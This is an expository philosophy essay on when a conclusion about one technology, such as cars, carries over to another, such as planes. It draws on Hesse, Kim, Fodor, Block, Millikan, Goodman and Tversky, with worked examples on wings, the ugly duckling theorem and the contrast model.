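# Shared function as a basis for comparing technologies

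## The dispute, and how an argument from analogy is built

A car and a plane are both vehicles. Each has wheels, an engine and seats, and carries people from one place to another. But they move in very different ways. A car rolls along a road that bears its weight the whole way, while a plane stays up because air moving over its wings produces lift.

People compare technologies to learn about an unfamiliar one from a familiar one. Forecasters and judges both do this, but they disagree about which shared features justify drawing conclusions. Some rely on shared purpose and treat cars as a fair guide to planes because both carry people. Others consider shared purpose too weak a connection, since horses carry people too, and prefer observable features such as wheels.

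People in this dispute tend to confuse how similar cars and planes are with whether a particular fact about cars is also true of planes. Roads and airports both fill up when school holidays begin, because many people want to travel at once. But a driver whose engine fails can brake, pull over and get out. A pilot whose engines fail can't stop in midair, because the wings give lift only while the plane keeps moving through the air. So holiday crowding carries over from cars to planes, but the option of stopping when an engine fails does not. The overall similarity between cars and planes is the same in both cases, so even an exact measure of it could not show which property carries over.

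### The form of the argument

Carrying a conclusion across from one thing to another is an argument from analogy. Adapted slightly from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), it has three lines, where S is the source (the familiar thing) and T is the target (the thing in question):

1. S and T are alike in certain known respects.
2. S has a further property, Q.
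3. So, plausibly, T has Q too, or something close to it.

Q is the projected property. The conclusion goes beyond the premises, so both premises can be true and the conclusion false. Norton gives two contrasting cases in *The Material Theory of Induction*. Galileo saw shadows on the Moon that moved and changed shape as mountain shadows do on Earth, and he correctly concluded that the Moon has mountains. He also saw depressions that resemble the Earth's seas, but the Moon has no seas. Both cases have the same source, target and form of argument.

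An obvious way to sort good arguments from analogy from bad ones is to count known similarities and differences. The conclusion then gets a degree of support, always above zero, that rises with the number of similarities and falls with the number of differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects this rule because it lets too much through, and borrows an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. The example compares "has the same colour as", said of swans, with "is the same length as", said of line segments. Each relation holds between a thing and itself, holds in both directions, and, if it holds between A and B and between B and C, also holds between A and C. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, so the counting rule gives some support to the absurd conclusion that lines of equal length do too, even though the similarities between the relations are irrelevant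 to that conclusion.

In practice, people also argue about relevance. *analogy bank for ai safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, works through the argument that governments should regulate AI because they regulate cigarettes. An opponent can attack the second line and deny that governments are right to regulate cigarettes. More often, the opponent attacks the likeness by objecting that tobacco companies have a record of lying to the public and AI laboratories do not. The defender answers that regulation never depended on the lying, but on the danger, which both products share. By this point they are disputing which facts about tobacco the case for regulation rests on, not the facts themselves.

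### Hesse's table

The philosopher of science Mary Hesse set out such arguments in two columns, one for the source and one for the target, to make the point in dispute visible. *Analogy in the natural sciences* (Bartha, 2015) reproduces her simplest table, on whether there are humans on the Moon. The Earth and the Moon are both spherical, but only the Earth has an atmosphere. In the row for humans, the Earth's column has "humans" and the Moon's has a question mark.

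Here is the same kind of table for a person who knows cars well and planes only by sight, with a third column for labels:

| Car (source) | Plane (target) | |
|---|---|---|
| carries people | carries people | positive analogy |
| has wheels, an engine and seats | has wheels, an engine and seats | positive analogy |
| the road bears its weight | lift bears its weight in flight | negative analogy |
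| the engine turns the wheels | the wheels turn freely, and a propeller or jet moves the plane | negative analogy |
| is in heavy demand when school holidays begin | ? | neutral analogy |
| can stop safely if its engine fails | ? | neutral analogy |

Hesse's horizontal relations run across the rows, from car to plane, and consist of likenesses and differences. Her vertical relations run down a column and connect the properties of one thing. She wrote that in most cases they are causal. For example, demand for cars jumps at the start of the holidays partly because cars carry people, and both of these properties are in the left-hand column.

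At least some of the labels are older than the table. Keynes (1921), in *Induction and Analogy*, a part of his *Treatise on Probability*, called the resemblances between two objects the positive analogy and the differences the negative analogy. He also distinguished the analogy a person knows about from the total analogy that complete knowledge would reveal. Hesse's neutral analogy covers the gap between these two. It consists of the properties of the source for which nobody yet knows whether the target has a counterpart. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models* illustrates the three kinds with a model aircraft in a wind tunnel. The model has the same ratio of wing length to tail length as the real aircraft (positive), but it is made of wood and the real aircraft is not (negative). Engineers run the test to learn about the remaining, neutral properties. Each of these is in fact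 either positive or negative, and the purpose of the argument is to make a reasonable guess about which before finding out.

The table helps explain the contrast between holidays and engine failure. Holiday demand depends on carrying people, which is in the positive analogy, while stopping safely depends on having a road underneath, which is in the negative analogy. Hesse reasoned in the same way about the Moon. If it lacks properties that humans need, the argument for humans there is weak or worthless, even if the Moon resembles the Earth in other ways, such as being round. The table thus draws attention to how the listed properties are connected rather than how many there are. Hesse went on to state conditions that a good analogical argument must meet, and Paul Bartha later did so in a different form.

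### Surface features, functions and mechanisms

The rows of the table mix three kinds of property, and much of the dispute comes from treating them as one kind. A surface feature, such as having wheels, is something a person can readily observe, considered apart from what it does or causes. A function is what a thing is for, or what people use it to do, though philosophers define it in several competing ways. A mechanism consists of the parts and processes by which a thing performs its function, such as an engine turning wheels that grip a road.

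Two technologies can be alike in appearance, mechanism or function without being alike in all three. The psychologists Gentner and Smith (2012), in *Analogical Reasoning*, give the example of a dishwasher and a clothes dryer, which may look alike but work quite differently. The petrol engines in a car and a water pump can work in the same way but serve unrelated purposes. Cars and planes share a function and several surface features, but differ in the mechanism that holds them up.

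Wheels are a slightly awkward example because they can belong under two of the headings. A wheel's appearance is a surface feature, but on the runway a plane's wheels also bear its weight and let it roll, just as a car's do. Someone who knows that a car's tyre can burst under load would be right to expect the same of a plane's tyre at landing. That inference depends on the wheel being a working part, and it would fail for wheels painted on the side. So "they both have wheels" can be a remark about appearance or about mechanism, and people who argue about whether it is a good reason may mean different things by it.

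### What "plausibly" means

The word "plausibly" in the third line of the argument has two senses. One is that the conclusion has become more probable. John Stuart Mill held that every resemblance makes the conclusion more probable, unless it is known to be irrelevant. The philosopher Thomas Reid seems to have had a similar idea in 1785, when he listed ways in which other planets are like the Earth (they orbit the Sun, they turn on an axis, several have moons) and thought it not unreasonable to suppose that they had living creatures.

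In the other sense, which philosophers call modal, a plausible idea is one that has passed a first screening and deserves investigation. Plausibility in this sense has no degrees. In 1769 Joseph Priestley considered why a hollow charged sphere exerts no electrical influence inside itself. A hollow shell of uniform density likewise exerts no gravity inside itself, and gravity weakens with the square of distance, so Priestley suggested that electrical force does too. Physicists at the time could not rule out many other laws, but the analogy gave them a reason to test this one. Benjamin Franklin had argued similarly twenty years earlier. He listed twelve respects in which lightning resembles the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, noted that metal points attract the fluid, asked whether they would also attract lightning, and ended, "Let the experiment be made."

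Whether analogies can do more than this is a matter of disagreement. On the Bayesian view of evidence, which treats degrees of belief as probabilities, evidence E confirms a hypothesis H, given background assumptions B, only if

P(H | E, B) > P(H | B),

that is, only if H is more probable with the evidence than without it. As *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (2016) reads the two philosophers, Hesse thought that some analogies can pass this test, provided that the likeness is between observable properties and goes beyond a shared set of equations. Bartha thought that none can, even in principle. Mathematicians face a version of the same problem with conjectures they cannot yet prove, and *Reasoning by Analogy in Mathematical Practice* (2022) asks what separates an analogy that justifies more trust in a conjecture from one that merely suggests it.

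An idea can be worth pursuing even when the analogy gives no reason to think it true. In *Of Water Drops and Atomic Nuclei*, Nyrup examines the model that treats the nucleus of an atom as a drop of liquid, and denies that physicists had reason to work on it because the analogy made it more plausible. *A Pursuit Worthiness Account of Analogies in Science* argues that the analogy raised the value of finding out whether the idea was true, because it let physicists apply their existing methods for modelling drops to the nucleus.

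People who dispute a comparison between technologies rarely say whether they expect it to make a conclusion likely or only to give a reason to investigate. Suppose that the planners of a town's first airport know only how traffic behaves on the roads. The comparison with cars gives them ample reason to look up when other airports are busiest, which takes an afternoon. They would be justified in hiring extra staff for July on the strength of the comparison alone only if it made a July peak in air traffic likely.

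### Four answers

There are roughly four views on what a person should look for before applying a conclusion about one technology to another, and some of them are compatible.

Those who trust comparisons based on shared function argue that technologies with the same use have to meet the same demands. People ride in both cars and planes, so whatever is true of cars because people ride in them is probably true of planes too.

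Those who trust only shared mechanism reply that a thing behaves as it does because of its parts and processes, and that two things can serve the same purpose while behaving quite differently. The logician George Joyce came close to this view in 1936. In a passage Norton quotes, Joyce held that an analogy's worth depends entirely on a causal connection between the shared feature and the one being inferred.

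Others hold that the choice between function and mechanism depends on the purpose of the comparison. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) summarises the work of the psychologist Keith Holyoak, who defined analogy as "similarity with respect to a goal". On this view, a terminal planner and a crash investigator would be right to sort the same vehicles differently.

The last answer is to treat analogy as a stopgap. William Stanley Jevons wrote in 1879 that people ought "never to rest satisfied with mere analogy" and should look for the general laws that govern the case. For the plane with the failed engine, that would mean working out how far it can glide without power instead of comparing it to a car.

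## What a shared function is and what can be predicted from it

Comparing technologies by shared function requires an account of what a function is. Philosophers have several, and they disagree even about objects as simple as bubble wrap.

### Four accounts of function

In 1957 the engineers Alfred Fielding and Marc Chavannes sealed two plastic sheets together with pockets of air between them. They hoped to sell it as textured wallpaper, but hardly anyone wanted it. Within a few years their company was selling it to firms that shipped fragile goods, and most people now think of it as packaging. Some gardeners tape it inside their greenhouses in winter to keep the heat in.

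Bubble wrap's designers intended it to decorate walls, but a gardener might use a roll of it for insulation. Its function is either decoration or insulation, depending on whether function means what the designer intended or what a person uses the thing to do.

The philosopher Robert Cummins proposed in 1975 that a part's function is its contribution to whatever ability of a larger system someone is trying to explain. Bubble wrap around a vase absorbs shocks, which helps explain how the parcel survives a fall. But this account counts many effects as functions. An investigator explaining why a warehouse burned so fast might cite the bubble wrap as fuel, and feeding the fire would then be its function in that system, although nobody would say that the wrap is for burning. In *Function Without Purpose*, Amundson and Lauder (1994) defend Cummins's notion for anatomy, where researchers often want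 to know how a jaw works and can leave aside what it is for.

The remaining account appeals to history. Larry Wright argued in 1973 that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Ruth Millikan later developed the idea in terms of copying. A thing's "proper function", as she calls it, is roughly what earlier things of its kind did that led to more of them being produced. Manufacturers keep making bubble wrap because earlier rolls protected goods and customers ordered more. So its proper function is to protect goods, even for the roll in the greenhouse or a roll whose bubbles have all burst. According to *An Alternative to Conceptual Analysis*, Millikan and Karen Neander wanted such a notion partly because it places things in categories like "heart", which includes hearts too diseased to pump.

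Cummins thought it was a mistake to explain the presence of hearts by what hearts do. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* quotes him as saying that the idea involves "a subtle yet fundamental misunderstanding of evolutionary theory". This objection has little force for artifacts, whether or not it is right about hearts. Manufacturers make more bubble wrap, for example, because they know what it does.

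Beth Preston argued in 1998 that we need both notions of function to understand artifacts, and Shaw (2016), in *Pluralism, Pragmatism and Functional Explanations*, counts her among the pluralists about function. On her view, the gardener's roll has the proper function of protecting goods and, in the greenhouse, the system function of holding in heat, and we don't need to choose between them.

The designer's intention is usually the least useful of the four for making predictions. Bubble wrap's inventors hoped it would be used as wallpaper, but this had no effect on its customers or competitors, who came from the packing trade. Current use matters more, because it determines who wants the thing and what they will put up with. The history of production matters too, since versions that do the job badly tend to disappear. Cars and planes are an easier case than bubble wrap, because designers,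 passengers and manufacturers mostly agree that both are for carrying people and goods.

### How broadly to describe a function

People who agree on what a function is can still disagree about how broadly to describe a technology's function. A car that takes a family to the coast carries people, moves heavy objects and saves time. A plane also carries people, a freight lift also moves heavy objects, and a washing machine also saves time. If the description is as broad as "makes life easier", nearly every technology ever sold has the same function. Someone can therefore claim that almost any two technologies share a function by describing it broadly enough, or deny that they do by describing it more narrowly. For example, they could point out that cars go from door to door while planes only go between airports.

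A broader description covers more things, but they have less in common beyond that description. In *AI Snake Oil*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) illustrate the problem with an imaginary world where the only word for any means of transport is "vehicle". People there argue about whether vehicles are good for the environment without realising that one side means bicycles and the other means trucks. After a breakthrough in rocketry, customers call their car dealers to ask when the faster models will arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor think people now use "AI" in much the same way.

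The roboticist Rodney Brooks took up the remark in a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In his chapter, *AI Perception vs. Reality*, he adds skateboards, container ships and nuclear submarines to the list, and concludes that almost anything said about "vehicles" would be true of only a small fraction of them. He blames some of the hype about AI on the same looseness, since people hear a claim about one system and apply it to all of them. Language Log's *"AI" == "vehicle"?* (2025) praises the comparison as clearer than the blogger's usual complaint that "AI" had come to mean little more than a complicated computer program.

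Brooks overstates the point a little, because every vehicle on his list takes time to arrive and can collide with something. But someone who knew only those two facts would understand very little about submarines.

The remark is also weaker evidence against comparisons by function than it may seem. Vehicles share a broad use, but Narayanan and Kapoor complain that a chatbot and a bank's loan-assessment software differ in what people use them for, as well as in how they work and how they fail. If they are right, the word "AI" groups things that do not share a function at any useful level, so the trouble it causes does not come from comparing things by function.

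One remedy is to narrow the category until its members have more in common, but this can make the results trivial. Millikan (1999), in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, discusses the philosopher David Papineau's claim that every hot water heater has a thermostat. She grew up with one that did not, a tank built over the family's coal furnace, and when camping she heated water for showers by leaving a black plastic container in the sun. A defender of the claim could refuse to call these hot water heaters. The claim would then be true by definition, and nobody would learn anything about heating water from it.

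### The argument from jade

Even if people agree on a function and describe it at a sensible level, there is a general argument that they can't expect to predict much from it. The argument comes from a debate about the mind, over multiple realization, where one function or state has many possible mechanisms. In 1967 Hilary Putnam pointed out that mammals, reptiles and octopuses all seem to feel pain, although their brains are very different, so pain is unlikely to be a single brain state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* notes that the same is true of ordinary things with a job to do, such as mousetraps. A spring, a sheet of glue and a cage with a trapdoor can all catch mice.

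Putnam and his allies concluded that psychology does not reduce to physics, and thought this good news for psychology as a separate science. Jaegwon Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, accepted their starting point and drew a conclusion they did not want. If pain really has such different mechanisms, he argued, there can be no single science of it. Put in terms of technologies, his argument runs:

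1. Things with the same function can have very different mechanisms.
2. Whatever else such a thing does, it does because of its mechanism.
3. Finding that one mechanism produces a property gives little reason to expect the property from a very different mechanism.
4. So finding a further property in one thing with a given function gives little reason to expect it in another.

A category is projectible when finding a property in some of its members is a reason to expect it in others. The conclusion is that functional categories are not projectible.

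Kim supports the third premise with the example of jade. Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures, though people once thought it was one. Suppose that millions of samples of jade have all been green, but every one of them was jadeite. The samples are strong evidence that jadeite is green, but no evidence about nephrite. "Jade is green" is therefore two claims joined together, and the samples support only the one about jadeite.

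Kim argues that the samples don't support the claim about all jade just because every one of them was jade. If they did, confirmation would be far too easy. Ned Block's *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back* (1996) restates the argument with a medical example. Suppose ibuprofen has helped 50,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Each of them also belongs to the category of people who have arthritis or lupus. If that category were projectible, the 50,000 cases would be good evidence that ibuprofen helps everyone in it, and therefore everyone with lupus, even though none of the patients had lupus. The same reasoning would allow observations of Fs that are G to confirm that all Hs are G, for any H.

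One objection is that any category can be split in two. Emeralds are either African or not African, and nobody thinks this makes it risky to generalise about them. Kim agrees, and replies that generalising is risky only when the two halves differ in the relevant way. For technologies, this means the argument is only as strong as the difference between the mechanisms, and judging its strength requires examining them.

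The second premise rests on Kim's principle that a particular pain can cause exactly what its underlying physical state can cause. Otherwise pains would have causal powers with no source. So if sharp pains at random intervals make humans anxious, they do so because of how human brains are wired. Martians with different wiring might feel pain without becoming anxious, so we could not predict their reaction from evidence about humans.

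The failed-engine case fits this pattern. "Vehicles can stop safely when their engines fail" would pass a test on a million cars. But it combines a claim about cars with claims about planes, boats and helicopters, and the test is evidence only about cars. In Block's similar example, secobarbital and diazepam are chemically different drugs that put people to sleep in different ways. If every sample of secobarbital turned out to cause cancer, that would be a poor reason to suspect that diazepam does too.

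Kim thinks human brains are similar enough for a science of human pain, and that there could be another science of reptile pain, so he does not conclude that psychology is bogus. He remarks that people probably resemble one another less than cars of a single Chevrolet model do. His argument therefore allows inferences from one car of that model to another, and casts doubt only on inferences from cars to everything else that does the same job.

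### Fodor's replies

Kim's main opponent was Jerry Fodor, whose *Special Sciences* (1974) had defended the independence of fields like psychology and economics. One of Fodor's examples was Gresham's law. When two kinds of money have the same face value but one is worth more in itself, people hoard the more valuable kind and spend the other. Money has no particular mechanism. People have used gold coins, paper notes and entries in a bank's records as money, and these have nothing interesting in common for a physicist. Yet when Germany issued huge quantities of paper money in the 1920s, people hoarded gold, as the law predicts. Money therefore seems to be a functional category that projects very well.

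Fodor (1997) answered Kim directly in a second paper called *Special Sciences*. Barry Loewer's *Why Is There Anything Except Physics?* (2009) sets out the main replies. One is that fields like economics exist and have found dependable regularities whose underlying mechanisms vary. Another is that whether evidence confirms a generalisation depends on the terms used to state it. So a functional category like "pain" could be projectible although the list of its mechanisms, "human state N, or reptile state R, or Martian state M", is not, even if both pick out exactly the same cases. Kim had anticipated this reply in 1992 and objected that it only shows where the problem lies. Loewer sides with Fodor on this point.

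Block also reports Fodor's objection that Kim missed a difference between jade and pain. Only jadeite and nephrite could count as jade, but the list of possible mechanisms for pain is open, since a creature made of silicon might feel pain even if none ever has. Block thinks this difference helps Kim, and he seems to be right, because an open-ended list of unlike mechanisms looks even less projectible than a list of two.

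That leaves the question of why there are any regularities when the mechanisms are so different. Fodor admitted that he did not know. Loewer finds the resulting position "immensely implausible". He argues that if the laws of physics already settle how every particle moves, separate laws of economics would be redundant.

Gresham's law holds for both gold and paper because the same sort of people handle both, and they prefer to keep the more valuable kind. The regularity comes from the users, who stay the same when the material changes. Similarly, the holiday rush at airports would be just as great if planes flew by some entirely different means. This is a problem for Kim's second premise when it is applied to technology, but not when it is applied to pain, the case Kim cared about most, because pains don't have users.

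Kim could answer that customers are part of the mechanism by which an economy works, so the prediction still relies on a shared mechanism. That seems true. But a person can know that cars and planes share this part by knowing that they serve the same people, without knowing how either machine works.

### What a common task imposes

The strongest argument for comparing technologies by function is that those that do the same job share more than their users. They also have to meet some of the same demands. Anything that carries people has to bear their weight and keep them breathing, whatever moves it. Passengers compare it with their other ways of travelling, so a cheap, quick train can take customers from both road and air travel. They care much more about failures that injure them than about failures that scratch the paint. If the transport is fast and cheap enough, families can live farther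 apart and still visit one another.

Block states the argument most carefully. His Disney Principle holds that the laws of nature limit the ways of making something that does a given job. The name comes from Walt Disney films, in which teacups think and talk, whereas a real object would need more structure than a teacup has to do that. Selection and design both favour forms that work, and the laws of nature allow few of them. An eye, for instance, has to let light through to a sensitive surface without scrambling the information in it, and only some materials are transparent enough. The harder the job, the fewer the ways to do it, and the more the things that do it tend to resemble one another. Pens have an easy job, so they share little beyond obvious properties such as not dissolving in ink.

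Block therefore separates design properties from realization properties. Design properties are those that selection, learning or design would tend to produce in anything that does the job, while realization properties are by-products of a particular mechanism. His best example of a design property comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who studied how animals and people extend what they learn from one thing to similar things. In all the data Shepard examined, from pigeons judging colours to people learning Morse code, the tendency to generalise falls off roughly exponentially as things become less alike. Shepard also showed that a good engineer would build in this curve, given a few simple assumptions about the creature's needs. So Block would expect to find it in the next evolved animal, and even in an artificial creature built for general intelligence.

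His example of a realization property comes from American airmen of the Second World War. When their sinuses expanded in unpressurised planes, some of them felt pain from old dental work done without a local anaesthetic. The function of pain gives no reason to expect this. It probably depends on how human nerves happen to work, and a creature with different nerves would probably not have it.

Block concludes that every category projects well for some properties and badly for others, and always by degrees. He even doubts Kim's verdict on jade. People classify jadeite and nephrite together because they look alike, so a million green samples of jadeite give at least some reason to expect nephrite to be green.

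He also warns that it is easy to invent requirements. Pain distracts people and so makes them attend to an injury, but it doesn't follow that any creature with pain must be distractible. Someone running from a bear on a sprained ankle would do better to think about the bear. People who reason about what a task requires of a technology run the same risk. It helps to check a supposed requirement against something else that does the same job in a different way.

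Millikan is more sceptical. She grants that selection explains why different mechanisms come to do the same job. Fish, penguins, alligators and otters swim with very similar motions, using entirely different bones and muscles. But she denies that this gives any reason to expect further similarities, and adds that frogs don't swim underwater as fish do. In her view, inferences from one thing to another succeed because people or nature copied both from the same models, or shaped both in the same surroundings. Her example is a car, the 1969 Plymouth Valiant. Anyone who had owned one knew that another would probably have rusty fenders before the body gave out, because the same factories had built both to a single plan.

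Her account allows function a larger role than she suggests, however. She says that chairs resemble one another partly because their makers copy earlier chairs, and partly because they all have to fit human bodies and tastes, which don't vary much. The second reason follows from what chairs are for. Cars and planes are also connected by both copying and function. The Wright brothers were bicycle makers who drove their propellers with chains and a petrol engine, and road vehicles had rubber tyres well before planes did. So when a fact about car tyres is also true of plane tyres, copying is part of the reason.

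Lawrence Shapiro posed a dilemma that further challenges the case for function. If two things do a job through a common causal feature, that feature explains whatever else they share, and the function adds nothing to the explanation. If they share no such feature, they are unlikely to share anything beyond the job. Alexander Rosenberg (2001) describes this dilemma but rejects it, replying that Shapiro overlooked the most important source of multiple mechanisms in nature.

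One can grant much of the dilemma when comparing technologies. Shared users, surroundings and physical limits probably explain the similarities. But people often discover that two technologies share these things because they know that both do the same job. Kim and Millikan also ask whether a function could support laws, while the planners of the town's first airport needed something much weaker than a law.

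### A test on wings

Insects, birds, bats and the extinct pterosaurs evolved powered flight separately, so their wings do the same job but were not inherited from a common flying ancestor. If a shared function imposes shared properties, we should be able to find them by comparing these wings.

In 1843 the anatomist Richard Owen defined organs as analogous when they have the same function in different animals, and as homologous when they are the same organ in different animals, whatever its form and function. Biologists now explain homology by common descent. A bird's wing and an insect's wing are only analogous. A bird's wing and a bat's wing are homologous as forelimbs, because both animals inherited forelimbs from a common ancestor. However, they are analogous as wings, because that ancestor could not fly.

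| | Birds | Bats | Insects |
|---|---|---|---|
| overall form | broad, thin and light | broad, thin and light | broad, thin and light |
| how the wing makes thrust | flapping | flapping | flapping |
| flying surface | feathers | skin | cuticle, the material of an insect's shell |
| support | arm and partly fused hand bones | arm and very long finger bones | a network of veins |
| after damage | a new feather grows at the next moult | the skin heals | an adult's wing stays torn |

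The top two rows converged, and physics explains why. A wing has to push enough air downwards to hold the animal up, and a heavy or narrow wing does that poorly. For steady, level flight the relation is

W = ½ρv²SC,

where W is the flyer's weight, ρ the density of the air, v the speed, S the area of the wings, and C a number that depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the air. With the other quantities fixed, a flyer that carries four times as much weight on each square metre of wing has to go twice as fast. Feathers, skin and cuticle make no difference except through C. Planes obey the same relation without flapping, which is one reason they turn up so often in arguments about whether AI has to work like a brain.

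The lower rows did not converge. Someone who had studied only birds could have predicted the rough outline of a bat's wing, and might have made a fair guess at the bat's flying speed from its weight and wing area. But they would have been wrong about what the wing is made of and how it recovers from a tear.

Homology is the better guide to those properties. A human arm and a bat's wing each have one bone above the elbow and two below it, then a wrist and fingers. Human hands and bat wings do different jobs, but a person who knows the human skeleton can name most of the bones in the wing and correctly expect that a cut in the wing's skin can heal. Millikan's account predicts this pattern, with inheritance as the form of copying.

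The test somewhat favors function, though, because "wing" describes a way of flying as well as a function. If the function is just "staying up in the air", it includes hot-air balloons, which are neither thin nor flat and can hang still in calm air, and the formula predicts nothing about them. The convergence appears only when the description of the function includes some of the mechanism.

### Which properties follow from function

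For technologies, shared use is a good guide to the properties that depend on people. Two technologies that do the same job for the same customers will tend to be in demand at the same times and to compete with each other. Their customers will also judge them by similar measures, such as price and journey time, and will mind similar kinds of harm. These things can often be predicted without knowing how either technology works. The job also imposes some physical requirements but, as with wings, how many depends on how narrowly people describe the job.

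Function is a poor guide to properties that come from the machine itself, such as what it runs on, how it breaks, what waste it leaves and how people repair it. Nuclear and solar power both supply electricity, and so face the same evening peak in demand, but only solar power stops generating at sunset. Even a failure that customers fear equally in two technologies can happen quite differently in each, as engine failure does in cars and planes.

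A technology's effects on society tend to come partly from its function and partly from how it performs that function. Cars and planes both made distant places easier to reach, so both let people take jobs farther from their relatives. But cars can stop almost anywhere along a road, which helped suburbs spread out around cities. Planes need long runways, so their passengers, and the hotels and warehouses that follow, are concentrated around a small number of airports.

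## Whether two technologies have an overall degree of similarity

People often call two technologies very similar or very different without saying in what way. They treat similarity as a kind of distance, so that a car is near a plane and far from a toaster regardless of why someone is comparing them. Some philosophers doubt that such a distance exists.

### Goodman's objection

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the best-known case against overall similarity in *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, first published in 1970. He compared similarity to motion. A suitcase in the hold of a flying plane is stationary relative to the plane but moving relative to the ground, so "the suitcase is moving" is incomplete until someone says what it is moving relative to. Likewise, "cars and planes are similar" is incomplete until someone says in what respect.

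Goodman thought similarity was more problematic than motion, however. Adding a frame of reference completes a claim about motion, but once we state the respect in which two things are similar, the word "similar" becomes redundant. "Cars and planes are similar in that both carry people" means no more than "cars and planes both carry people".

Many comparisons involve several features, and Goodman pointed out that the importance of each feature changes with the person and the occasion. When bags pile up at an airport check-in desk, a bystander may notice their shapes and colours, but the pilot cares about their weight and the owners care about where they are going. Each would sort the bags differently. In another of his examples, one glass holds water, a second holds hydrochloric acid, and a third holds water dyed bright red with vegetable dye. The first two look the most alike because both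 liquids are colourless, but to someone who is thirsty, the first and third are more alike because both contain water.

Goodman also denied that similarity can justify a prediction. Suppose someone measures the pressure and volume of a material several times and plots the results. Wherever the next point falls, some curve runs through it and all the earlier ones, so it will resemble them in lying on that curve. He was therefore quite certain that the future would resemble the past, but he did not know how. A pilot whose engines have failed can be just as certain that the plane will still resemble a car in some way, but that does not help the pilot decide what to do.

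### The ugly duckling theorem

A natural reply to Goodman is that two things are more similar the more properties they share. The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that every pair of things shares the same number of properties if we are generous about what counts as one. He called this the theorem of the ugly duckling, because it seems to imply that an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans.

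The simple form of the proof needs only counting. Take N distinct objects, and treat every group that can be made from them as a predicate, which is true of the objects in the group and false of the others. Each object can be either in a group or out of it, so there are 2^N groups, including the one with no members. Now choose any two of the objects and count the groups that contain both. Those two have to be in, while each of the remaining N − 2 objects can be in or out. The number of predicates that the two objects share is therefore

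2^(N−2).

Nothing in the argument depends on which two objects we chose, so the number is the same for every pair.

With a car, a plane, an ordinary bicycle and a toaster, there are 16 predicates, and every pair shares 4 of them. It is tempting to think that most of these must be absurd, but plain English can express them:

| Shared by the car and the plane | Shared by the car and the toaster |
|---|---|
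| is manufactured (true of all four) | is manufactured (true of all four) |
| uses fuel or electricity (all but the bicycle) | uses fuel or electricity (all but the bicycle) |
| carries people (all but the toaster) | can't fly (all but the plane) |
| carries people and uses fuel or electricity (these two only) | can't fly and uses fuel or electricity (these two only) |

For each pair there are also four predicates true of only the first object, four true of only the second and four true of neither. So every pair shares 4 of the 12 predicates true of at least one of the two, or one third. Adding a boat and a hairdryer to the list would change the counts but not the proportion.

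Hardly anyone believes that a car is as similar to a toaster as it is to a plane, and Ben Blumson's *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* (2022) examines how to avoid this conclusion. Philosophers often attribute the problem to there being infinitely many possible predicates, but Blumson points out that it already arises with a few objects. A more popular response is to deny that every predicate stands for a real property, and to treat predicates such as "can't fly" as only ways of talking. The difficulty is choosing the right predicates to discard. If we keep only the most specific ones, each true of a single object, no two objects have anything in common and every pair is equally dissimilar.

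In his essay *Natural Kinds*, W. V. Quine (1969) considered a rule that admits only properties shared by significantly similar things. He objected that such a rule takes similarity for granted, so it can't be used to define similarity.

Blumson prefers to count all the properties but give more weight to those that are more natural or important. Goodman had already considered weighting by importance, and objected that importance varies with context and interests. This objection is less damaging to comparisons between technologies than it sounds, because people usually compare technologies with a question in mind. But the weights, and therefore the degree of similarity, can change with the question.

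### Tversky's formula

The psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a formula that allows for this. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, described each object as a set of features. If A is the set of features of object a, and B is the set of features of object b, then the similarity of a to b is

s(a,b) = θf(A∩B) − αf(A−B) − βf(B−A).

Here A∩B contains the features that both objects have, A−B those that only a has, and B−A those that only b has. The function f gives the total weight of a set of features. The nonnegative numbers θ, α and β determine how much the shared features add to the similarity and how much the features unique to each object subtract from it. Tversky called this the contrast model.

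Suppose we ask whether a passenger plane is more similar to a bus or to a glider. Below are two illustrative sets of weights, one for an airport planner who wants to know when planes will be busy and one for an investigator who wants to know what happens when the engines fail in the air.

| Feature | Which have it | Weight for the planner | Weight for the investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| carries paying passengers to a timetable | plane, bus | 6 | 2 |
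| has an engine | plane, bus | 2 | 2 |
| stays up by lift | plane, glider | 2 | 6 |
| has a road under it for the whole trip | bus | 2 | 6 |
| relies on rising air to climb | glider | 2 | 2 |

Let θ be 1, and let α and β both be ½. For the planner, the features that the plane shares with the bus weigh 8, and each vehicle has 2 of its own:

- plane and bus: 8 − ½(2) − ½(2) = 6
- plane and glider: 2 − ½(8) − ½(2) = −3

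With the investigator's weights, the order reverses:

- plane and bus: 4 − ½(6) − ½(6) = −2
- plane and glider: 6 − ½(4) − ½(2) = 3

It is sensible to say that an airliner is more like a bus than a glider, and also sensible to say the opposite. Airports and bus stations fill up at the same holidays, while gliding clubs don't. But a plane without engine power is a kind of glider. In 1983 an Air Canada airliner ran out of fuel in flight, and its captain, who also flew gliders, used a gliding technique to land it on an old air force runway at Gimli, Manitoba.

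The formula doesn't determine what the weights should be. To fill in the investigator's column, someone must already know that lift matters more than timetables when an engine fails, and a person who knows that has little need for the total. Tversky acknowledged part of this problem when he said that people select a limited list of relevant features before they compare two things. His model starts from that list. How people should select the features is a separate question about criteria of relevance.

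### How stable people's judgments are

When people rate overall similarity without being given a purpose, their answers are not close to random, though Goodman's argument might suggest they would be. Tversky showed this with vehicles. He asked 48 people to rate the similarity of every pair in a set of 12, including a car, a bus, an airplane, a bicycle, an elevator and a sled. Another 40 people had 70 seconds per vehicle to list its features. They listed 324 features in all, the most for the airplane (71) and the fewest for the sled (21).

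The lists predicted the ratings fairly well. The correlation between the average ratings and a simple count of shared and unshared features was 0.72, where 1 would be a perfect match. It rose to 0.87 when Tversky gave more weight to features that more people had mentioned. So "overall similarity" does refer to something, at least among people with a common background (the subjects were all Israeli college students) who are thinking about familiar things. But the study measured how alike the vehicles seemed to the students, and didn't test whether a high rating made it safer to infer a further fact about one vehicle from another.

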